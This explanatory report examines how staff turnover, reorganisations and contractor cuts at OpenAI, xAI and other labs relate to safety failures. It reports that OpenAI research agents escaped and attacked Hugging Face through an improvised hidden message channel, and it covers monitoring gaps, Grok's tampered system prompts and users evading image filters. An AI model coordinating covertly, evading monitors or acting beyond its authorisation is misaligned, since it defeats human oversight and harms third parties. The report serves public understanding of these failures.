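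Axios cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation as the models' escapes came to light. The reorganisation could have contributed to the escapes if it had already begun in May or June. People often decide to leave, and managers often plan reorganisations, well before any announcement. In the meantime, a manager who is about to go may pay less attention, and staff may be unsure whom to tell about a problem. The best evidence that the reorganisation contributed would be something like a warning sent to a manager who had already changed jobs, and nobody has published one.

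Among the earlier changes, the turnover at Preparedness is the most plausible cause, because the team dealt with dangerous cyber abilities. A leader with several years in the role might have had staff treat unexpected contact between agents as a reason to stop a test. But Preparedness had a head in May and June, and Scandinaro had come from another leading laboratory. OpenAI also calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. If so, none of his predecessors could have seen a similar case, though they might still have worried sooner.

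Vallone's departure and the end of Mission Alignment are much less likely causes. Vallone worked on ChatGPT's conversations with users, and Mission Alignment, Achiam's team, promoted the company's mission. There is no sign that either helped supervise security tests.

Rapid hiring could have had a similar effect to departures, because a new engineer on call may not know which alerts to treat as suspicious. Zeki Research's growth estimate implies that about half of OpenAI's researchers and engineers had joined within a year. Testing whether inexperience played a part would require knowing who was on call on 27 June, how long they had worked there and what instructions they had, but OpenAI has not published those details.

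The report gives stronger evidence that current employees failed to pass on what they knew. One team learned of the improvised message channel in late May, and responders identified it again on 27 June. Eight days later, on 5 July, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know it existed. The information was at most 40 days old, and there is no indication that the people who had it had left.

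The decision of 27 June was a different kind of failure, because the responders had the main facts and the on-call staff judged that the test could continue. Such judgement is partly tacit, and a veteran might have stopped the test. A veteran might also have let it continue, reasoning that a cybersecurity test is supposed to produce alarming behaviour and that, as far as anyone on duty knew, the agents were still inside OpenAI's network.

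OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety incident and security incident, so recognising it could require expertise from several teams. Someone trained in security would naturally look for the weakness the agents had used and close it, as responders did on 5 July. An alignment specialist might have asked why so many agents were cooperating. Under the July reorganisation, safety staff work more closely with researchers, but that doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the security staff who receive the alerts.

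A gap in monitoring also contributed, regardless of who was on duty. OpenAI had a system that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but used it mainly to monitor staff's everyday use of coding agents rather than research tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI made it knowing what to look for.

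### Whether any inquiry examined staffing

OpenAI asked two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent review. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and talked to staff. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. All three missed signals came before those dates. The reviewers concentrated on how the agents behaved and cooperated, so their report can't show why staff failed to act in May and June.

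OpenAI says its report focuses on technical lessons and that a separate review of how it responds to such incidents is continuing. That review would be the natural place to examine whether a vacancy, a reorganisation or a shortage of experienced staff played a part.

Government investigators can ask for documents that OpenAI might prefer to keep private. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and The Next Web reports that 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its records. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He also alleged that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

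OpenAI can contest Bonta's accusation, and a culture of haste is a different cause from the loss of particular people. The lawsuit could still produce useful evidence, such as on-call rotas, messages about the May observation or a manager's request for more staff. No inquiry is known to have published a finding on whether staffing changes contributed to the incident.

### The dispute over Preparedness

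The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as cyber and biological risk, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 17 August 2026).

The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. ETV Bharat received the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Next Web added the denial to its own article, which it admitted publishing without first asking OpenAI for comment. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by then.

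The two accounts agree that specialists in different parts of the company handle different risks and that Scandinaro no longer leads the work, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI could support its denial by showing that the specialists share a budget, meet regularly and have someone whose main job is to combine their assessments. Jain can combine the assessments, but she is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety systems.

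OpenAI spread preparedness work among several teams in 2025, hired a new head of preparedness in February 2026, and by August had again divided the work among specialists in separate fields. Either structure might work if the company kept it for long enough, but each change requires people to hand over work and makes it harder for colleagues to know whom to warn.

OpenAI kept the framework itself. In early August it slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. So the company could still make an awkward decision after the reported break-up. But that decision may have depended on tests and thresholds designed while the team had its own head, so it is weak evidence of how well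 OpenAI will update them under the new arrangement.

### Risk work inside research teams, or apart from them

In a memo about the July merger, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The advantage, as when OpenAI moved its Superalignment researchers in 2024, is that staff can notice problems early, while they are still easy to fix. A separate team may see the model only when the company is ready to release it and delay is expensive. The Next Web adds that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

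An independent safety team also has practical advantages. A safety researcher whose manager is also responsible for the model's progress may find it harder to ask for a delay. With a separate team, outsiders know whom to hold responsible for an assessment. The team can also keep its own records of past decisions and compare risks across the company. When specialists are spread across several teams, each team may keep good notes on one kind of risk while nobody notices that two small problems have the same cause.

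The Hugging Face incident supports parts of both arguments. In May, employees were close enough to the work to notice what the agents were doing, as Chen's argument would predict. But the people who needed that information did not receive it, and a central team ought to be good at collecting such observations. OpenAI had a Preparedness team with its own head throughout May and June, yet the failure still occurred. The incident involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a team that mainly assessed models before launch might not have heard of it.

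A company can combine the two by placing safety researchers in model teams and giving someone outside those teams the authority to stop a test. OpenAI already has some of this, since its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders and a committee of its foundation's board oversees safety. But these bodies meet to consider evidence, and someone on call at night has to decide within minutes whether to stop a test. In its August report, OpenAI promised to specify which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may pause a test. This addresses the failures of May to July more directly than changing who manages safety staff.

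### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct without giving details.

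The three researchers said OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak, the main technical contact for METR, wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no examples and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes her as saying that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

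Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. To find out what a model intends, researchers rely heavily on its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. OpenAI had changed its models' design so they could do more processing before writing each piece of that text. This seems to make them more capable but may leave less of their reasoning for humans to read.

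Anyone with access to OpenAI's records could easily check the researchers' claims. IT requests would show whether Wang had asked for her access to be removed, and messages would show what Korbak sent to METR. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three wrote in their joint letter of 8 October that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts. Those board members and executives could confirm or deny this.

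Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him has some outside support. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes *Wall Street Journal* sources as saying that the dispute concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. This does not show whether the sharing broke a rule. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

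Both sides have reasons to present the case in their own favour. The researchers lost their jobs and want to protect their reputations, while a company that had punished dissent would be unlikely to admit it. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for not discussing former employees. Even if its public statements are all true, it might have forgiven the same conduct in someone less critical. There is not yet enough evidence to accept either explanation.

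The dismissals' effect on safety is easier to assess than OpenAI's motive. Korbak knew what METR had asked for, what OpenAI had supplied and probably which questions remained open. A guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, so he probably had no proper handover. OpenAI has not lost all of this knowledge, because METR and Redwood have published their findings and METR's staff can explain their side of the work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. Rebuilding trust between companies over these commitments may take longer than recovering Korbak's knowledge.

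The three also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they are right, the dismissals could make another failure like those of May and June more likely, because an employee who notices something odd may hesitate to mention it. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

### Outside assessors and other changes since October

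OpenAI has continued to work with METR, although the researchers feared it would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR will conduct two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which models learn by trial and error. ITPro reports that assessors can receive source code, training data and access to the engineers responsible.

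The rules for these assessments cover discussions with employees and the handling of disputes, so they meet part of the letter's request, at least for work with the four chosen organisations. Outside assessors may also keep knowledge that OpenAI loses when staff leave. For example, METR may still know which test a departed safety researcher distrusted and why, if the agreement lets it keep and use that information.

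OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists Control Room, introduced on 9 November as a way to track and stop AI workloads. It resembles a tool the company promised in August and should help responders who have decided to stop a test. On 27 June, however, the on-call staff decided to let the test run. A rule in the August report is more relevant to that decision, because OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone with little experience can follow that rule, so it depends less on a veteran being on duty.

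On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release, including incident response. Such a document gives new staff a starting point. Safety staff have continued to leave. India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* mentions that David Robinson, a safety lead, has also resigned.

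## xAI: founders, safety staff and the Grok failures

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, has published much less about its failures than OpenAI did about the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders have to rely on executives' posts, one lawsuit, and news reports that draw heavily on anonymous former employees. The company makes Grok, a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its main competitors. Grok also operates inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022 and merged with xAI in March 2025.

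### A new hire and the instruction of February 2025

A chatbot's system prompt is written instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Changing it requires no retraining, so one employee can quickly change the answers every user gets. In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print its instructions. One instruction was to ignore any source saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

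Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who ran engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him blaming a recent hire from OpenAI who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said the hire had changed the prompt without asking anyone, that xAI reversed the change once users noticed it, and that Musk was not involved. According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help, and that code reviewers had missed the change.

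The failed review is more informative than the employee's previous job. New staff don't yet know a company's unwritten rules, and one purpose of a review is to catch the resulting mistakes. If xAI had a rule against protecting its owner from criticism, Babuschkin's explanation suggests that xAI expected staff to pick it up from the culture. A written requirement for a second person to approve any instruction naming Musk would have worked regardless of how long the employee had been there.

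The employee may also have understood the culture better than Babuschkin suggested. Days earlier, xAI had patched Grok after it told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. A newcomer who had just watched colleagues fix that answer could easily have thought that another embarrassing answer about the two men needed fixing.

Babuschkin did not explain how reviewers missed a sentence that named the company's owner, or say whether anyone senior had complained about the posts. He offered no evidence for his statement that Musk was not involved, though it may be true. The prompt's edit history and the employee's messages would show who approved the change and why.

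Babuschkin argued that the system had worked because xAI let users see its prompts. Users caught the problem, but only after the instruction had affected Grok's answers. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the prompt also told Grok not to display its instructions, which Babuschkin described as a way to stop Grok from accidentally including them in answers.

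In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that someone had made an unauthorised change and that its review process "was circumvented". Reviewers had overlooked an earlier change in February, but this time someone bypassed them altogether. Inexperience can't fully explain a review process that staff could bypass, whoever made the second change. xAI promised more checks and, as Newsday reports, began publishing Grok's prompts on the software site GitHub, so users no longer had to get them from the chatbot.

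In July, Grok praised Hitler. xAI partly blamed "deprecated code", meaning old code that should no longer have been in use. Staff may have forgotten that it was still running, which would be a failure of institutional memory, but xAI's explanation isn't enough to confirm that. Babuschkin left the next month to start an investment firm, taking with him what he knew about the February review.

### Who left before the image failure

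In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter someone else's photograph. By the end of the month, users were asking it to undress real people, mostly women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It is hard to judge age from a picture, but another non-profit, AI Forensics, also found apparent minors in a sample of over 20,000 images.

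*Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, a CNN report by Gold, names three people who had announced in the preceding weeks that they were leaving xAI. Vincent Stark was head of product safety. Norman Mu led the safety team for reasoning and post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Alex Chen led post-training for Grok's personality and conduct. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that three senior employees in these areas announced their departures in early December. It doesn't name them, but they are almost certainly the same people.

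Neither article says the departures caused the failure. Gold describes a meeting around the same time where, according to an anonymous source, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator, but she does not say the three left because of it. In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), an anonymous former employee made an explicit link, saying Grok's turn towards sexual content was partly due to xAI letting the safety team go. That sounds like dismissal, but the three had announced their own exits, so he may have meant other people or used the phrase loosely.

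The dates make it unlikely that the December departures started the problem. A worker on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok had received frequent requests to undress people since spring 2025 and had complied with about 90% of them. The 90% figure is one person's recollection, but users were also complaining publicly by June, and one of their posts drew more than 27 million views. In December, every X user became able to make such requests, which explains the sudden surge at least as well as the resignations do.

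The departures could still have slowed xAI's response. A head of product safety might have insisted on testing the editor before its release on X, or argued for withdrawing it on the first day. Two of the Post's sources said X's safety staff already had trouble working out which xAI team to contact. Vacancies among senior safety staff would have made that harder. But nobody has published an example of a warning that went unanswered because its recipient had left.

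X's loss of engineers and an outside supplier may have mattered as much. Gold cites a report that in November X laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. Thorn, which supplies tools for detecting images of child abuse, told her it no longer worked directly with X. X typically found such images by matching them against a database of known ones, a method that can miss images Grok has just made. X would therefore have needed a new method when it had fewer engineers to build one.

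### Twelve founders, then one

xAI had twelve founders, including Musk. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted six departures by 11 February 2026. Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, had joined OpenAI in 2024. Christian Szegedy and Babuschkin left in 2025, and Greg Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced their exits on 9 and 10 February.

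The other five co-founders had reportedly left by the end of March. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) identifies the last two to leave as Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, and Ross Nordeen, whom Business Insider called Musk's "right-hand operator".

Musk described some of the February departures as part of a reorganisation that required "parting ways with some people". Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that he told staff the company would have four main areas: Grok's chat and voice products, coding, images and video, and software agents. He said velocity and acceleration were what mattered. *Elon Musk’s last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026) reports that in March he claimed xAI had not been built properly the first time and was being rebuilt "from the foundations up".

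Wu and Ba both posted friendly farewells, and Ba thanked Musk. Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, about people leaving over ethical concerns, groups them with Hitzig and Sharma, but neither founder's quoted farewell mentions such a concern. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had just acquired xAI, reportedly giving xAI's shareholders $250 billion in new shares. Some other staff who left that month said they were starting companies, and one complained that all the AI labs were building the same thing.

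The number of founders who left is therefore weak evidence that they opposed xAI's safety practices, though it does suggest that the company lost institutional memory, because they had made or witnessed many of its early decisions. Other long-serving employees may also remember those decisions, and rebuilding the system will make some of the old technical knowledge obsolete. But knowing the reasons for the 2025 prompt checks would still be useful, since the new Grok will presumably also have a system prompt.

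### What former employees say about safety

The harshest descriptions of safety work at xAI come from Field's two anonymous sources. One, who left in early 2026, called safety "a dead org" and said little review remained beyond basic filters for material such as child abuse images. The other said that there was "zero safety whatsoever", that for a long time engineers released changes without human review, and that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship. The first source said some filters remained, so "zero" was probably an exaggeration. Musk's new organisation chart did not include a safety team, although xAI was advertising safety jobs at about that time.

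The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* and Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness* repeat these interviews with Field's sources, so they add no independent corroboration.

For the Post's investigation, Siddiqui and colleagues talked to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymous, and obtained company documents. In one, a waiver, xAI asked staff who trained Grok to accept work with sexual and disturbing material. The reporters also verified source code in which xAI instructed one of its companion chatbots to be jealous, sexual and demanding of users' attention. These documents show that xAI deliberately made sexual products, but not that it wanted sexual images of real people without their consent. Its policy prohibited pornographic likenesses of people and any sexualisation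 of children.

Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and led work on its post-training tools, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He says he repeatedly warned that Grok could promote discrimination or help people make weapons of mass destruction. According to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, he alleges that Ba dismissed him in September 2025, the week he was due to present his safety findings.

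Nolan describes xAI co-founder Ba as leading the company's safety efforts, but Kim says in his complaint that Ba resisted them and told him that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented a model to avoid testing required in the European Union. If Kim is right, Ba's exit may have removed an obstacle to safety work, even though anyone counting departures would record it as the loss of a safety leader.

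Kim says Musk had ordered proper testing and eventually intervened, whereas Field's second source blames Musk for the lack of safety. Both accounts could be accurate, because an owner can insist on legally required tests and still object to limits on what a chatbot says or draws.

eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) notes that neither company immediately responded, and no court had tested the allegations when Kim filed them. Kim is seeking damages, and he sued days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public. A week earlier, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) had announced his new job at an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. His claims are still easier to check than those of Field's sources, because he names a supervisor, a model and a planned presentation.

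### Lost staff, a small team or a product decision

Product decisions are the best-supported explanation for the image failure. Three people told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI originally had staff skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two people said this had changed by summer 2025, and one said managers had allowed staff to label AI-generated nude images. Other evidence doesn't depend on former employees. Musk publicly promoted Grok's "spicy mode" in August and reposted edited pictures of himself and others in bikinis as the trend began.

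xAI also didn't need rare knowledge to prevent the worst images. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan a picture for children and make the model more cautious if it finds one. He said such checks take time and computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. In January, after the outcry, X and xAI said they would block revealing edits of real people in places where these were illegal. The Post found that people in the United States could still make them in the Grok app. If xAI could block the images in one country, allowing them in another was a choice.

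International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes users getting past Grok's filters with indirect wording. A larger safety team could have found more of these phrases before users did. Two of the Post's sources said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals. That team dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, so the figure may leave out people in product safety. According to a column in The Verge, it was unclear whether xAI had any safety team when it first released Grok.

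A single resignation badly hurts a team that small, so a shortage of staff would have made the December exits more damaging. xAI's leaders may have chosen to keep the team small, unless they had tried to hire safety staff and failed. The three explanations overlap, but each would leave different evidence in the company's records.

| Record | If the departures mattered most | If the team was always too small | If product decisions mattered most |
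| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of "undress" requests Grok refused each month | Falls after early December | Low or erratic throughout 2025 | Falls soon after a change in instructions or labelling rules |
| Safety review of the image editor before its release on X | Stops when the people responsible leave | Superficial or absent because nobody had time | Warns of the risk, and a manager overrules it |
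| Handover notes from Stark, Mu and Chen | Missing or unread | Long lists of unfinished work | Proposals that leaders had already rejected |
| Requests to hire safety staff | Replacements for recent leavers | Posts vacant since the team began | Refusals that cite growth or speed |

The worker's 90% estimate for the months since spring 2025 is evidence against a sudden change in December, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a small team or a deliberate policy. The review of the image editor would be the most useful record for answering that, because it would show whether anyone with authority knew the risk before the release. Kim's lawsuit may not produce the review, since he had left by then. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission have opened investigations into the image failure and have more reason to request it.

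## Data workers whose contracts end

About three months before the image failure, xAI dismissed at least 500 of the data workers who taught Grok how to answer. Data workers rarely get as much attention as departing founders, but their judgement partly determines what a filter or chatbot treats as harmful. Their work can end because the contractor withdraws, or because the client wants fewer workers, wants different ones, or stops trusting the contractor.

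### What data workers do for safety

Some of the web text used to train language models is violent or abusive, and there is too much text for any team to clean by hand. Developers instead pay workers to read a sample and mark whether each passage contains, say, hate speech or sexual abuse. Engineers then use these labels to train a separate program, called a classifier or filter, to sort text that nobody has read. The classifier can remove passages from training data and block a chatbot's answer before the user sees it.

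Other workers rate the chatbot's answers, for example by choosing the better of two replies or scoring one reply for accuracy and tone. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a program to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the program scores highly. If raters keep preferring a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one, the chatbot will tend to sound confident when it is wrong. Data workers also do red-teaming, writing prompts to provoke false, biased or dangerous answers so that developers can fix the cause.

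All of them work from written guidelines, which soon prove incomplete. A rule about threats may not mention song lyrics, for example, so the team agrees on a convention. The stored label shows what the team decided but not how close the decision was. Red-teamers also learn which prompts almost worked. Dr. Harbin, who worked on Google's Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic, told The Christian Science Monitor that the job was like correcting a school paper plagiarised from the internet. A rater who has corrected hundreds of responses has a fair idea where a model tends to go wrong.

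Not all of this experience is valuable. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who had a time estimate for each task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers who lack training or time may learn shortcuts that clients don't want. The two groups recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so the percentages may not hold for data workers generally.

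### Sama and OpenAI's filter

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi, to label text for a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo interviewed four of them anonymously and read hundreds of pages of company documents, including payslips.

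All four said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that staff could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. Perrigo found that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. BigDATAwire quotes a statement from Sama that it paid more than double Kenya's minimum wage. But Kenya has no single minimum wage, and the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than the most junior labellers earned after tax.

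Sama and the workers also disagreed about the workload. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said 70, which would allow nearly eight minutes each. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, so at the faster rate a worker would have had to skim them, which could affect the quality of the filter.

OpenAI's bill allows a rough check of the passages-per-shift figures. OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour and put the contracts' final value at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours, or roughly 1,330 nine-hour shifts. The workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, and between 200,000 and 333,000 at 150 to 250 a shift. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of passages, which fits Sama's figure better unless several people labelled each passage, a common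 way of checking labels.

Sama ended its work for OpenAI eight months early. Sama said it began a separate trial in February 2022 to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, which then sent further instructions that included illegal categories. It said it cancelled all the work after staff objected. OpenAI confirmed receiving 1,400 images but said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. It called the request a miscommunication and said it had not opened the files.

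Four employees said their managers gave a different reason, attributing the decision to a TIME investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, published on 14 February. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations may be true, since the image request could have caused a second scandal if it became public. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs.

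When a labelling contract ends, workers' doubts about hard cases can be lost. In early March, a labeller read a sexual story in which a character does not consent at first but later seems to take part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark it as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. By then Sama had told staff that the project was ending, and the project delivered its last labels that month. A yes-or-no label would not have told the engineers that she was unsure.

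Nobody appears to have measured whether ending the work early made the filter worse. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after the last delivery, so it either had enough labels or found more elsewhere. Sama later withdrew from content moderation more gradually. In January 2023 it announced that it would not renew a $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook and would stop all moderation work by March. It said it had spent the previous year helping clients make the change.

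### The Google raters at GlobalLogic

In August 2025, more than 200 contractors lost their jobs working on Google's AI products through Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic and other staffing firms. IANS's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, based on a WIRED investigation, describes at least two rounds of cuts with little or no warning. The workers, many of whom had master's degrees or doctorates, rated and rewrote answers for Gemini and for AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results.

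Andrew Lauzon, who had joined GlobalLogic in March 2024, learned by email on 15 August that his contract was over. When he asked why, the firm told him there had been a "ramp-down on the project". According to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), workers alleged that the cuts were part of a wider effort to silence protests about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic's records could help to settle this. Retaliation would be more likely if the firm cut people who had complained at a much higher rate than colleagues on the same tasks, while the official reason would be more plausible if it cut everyone on one project.

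Google replied that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their employment and working conditions. That may be legally correct, but Google didn't say in its reply whether it had asked for fewer raters or what it did to retain their knowledge.

GlobalLogic's raters had made a more specific complaint about Gemini eight months earlier. Until December 2024, they could skip questions whose answers they lacked the expertise to judge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that Google then told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. One rater objected that skipping had let someone better qualified take the task. TechCrunch had seen the written instructions, which corroborate the change.

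Google answered that raters also judge style and format, which needs no special knowledge. It added that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but together help measure how well its systems work. If so, losing good raters might not make Gemini worse, but Google could be slower to notice if it got worse for another reason. A doctor who gives a well-written but wrong legal answer high marks for style may raise the average unless someone reads the note, whereas skipping the question would leave an obvious gap in the data.

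No published measurement shows whether the August cuts affected the accuracy or safety of Google's products. Even if errors rose that autumn, it would be hard to attribute the rise to the cuts, because Google was also changing the models.

### xAI's generalist tutors

xAI announced its cuts by email on the evening of Friday 12 September 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* relays Business Insider's report that at least 500 people in the annotation team lost their jobs. This reduced the team, xAI's largest, from about 1,500 to 1,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. xAI was eliminating most jobs for generalist tutors, its name for annotators without a specialist field. It responded to questions by pointing to a post in which it promised to increase its specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine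 and finance.

These workers were contracted directly by xAI, so the company could have asked them what they knew. It also had time, because Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that xAI would pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November, 11 weeks after the layoffs. But The Decoder notes that they lost access to xAI's systems immediately. This protects confidential data, but workers would find it much harder to explain their labelling decisions without access to old examples.

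Just before the cuts, xAI had tutors take skills tests that were supposed to determine their future roles. xAI could use a test of medical knowledge to find good medical tutors, but not to find the people who remembered why the team began treating a certain kind of request as harassment. Some of the 1,000 tutors who stayed presumably remembered.

Former employees say xAI had already relaxed its labelling rules on sexual material by the summer, so the September cuts may not explain Grok's sexualised images in December. Nobody has published a comparison of Grok's answers before and after the tutors left, and one would also have to account for the vacancies in xAI's safety team.

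### Scale AI and the fear of a rival

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to several of Meta's competitors. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, was planning to leave (*Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*, 2025). Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025.

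Five sources told Reuters that Meta's competitors were afraid of exposing their research plans. Customers often gave Scale confidential data and prototype products so its workers could label examples or judge answers. A contractor can learn a lot from such tasks. For example, a sudden order for thousands of chemistry questions suggests that the customer is trying to improve its model's chemistry. Google declined to comment, and Scale said it was committed to protecting customers' data.

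*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who gave a different reason. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. Reuters' sources had already said that OpenAI decided to pull back several months before, which makes it less likely that the company invented this explanation afterwards. OpenAI's finance chief had said days before the spokesperson's statement that the company would keep working with Scale, but may have meant that the remaining work would continue for a while.

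The departures were part of a dispute between companies, and neither customer accused Scale's workers of poor labelling. Scale was among the largest employers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey. The survey found that some people who work for contractors like Scale are independent contractors with no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay.

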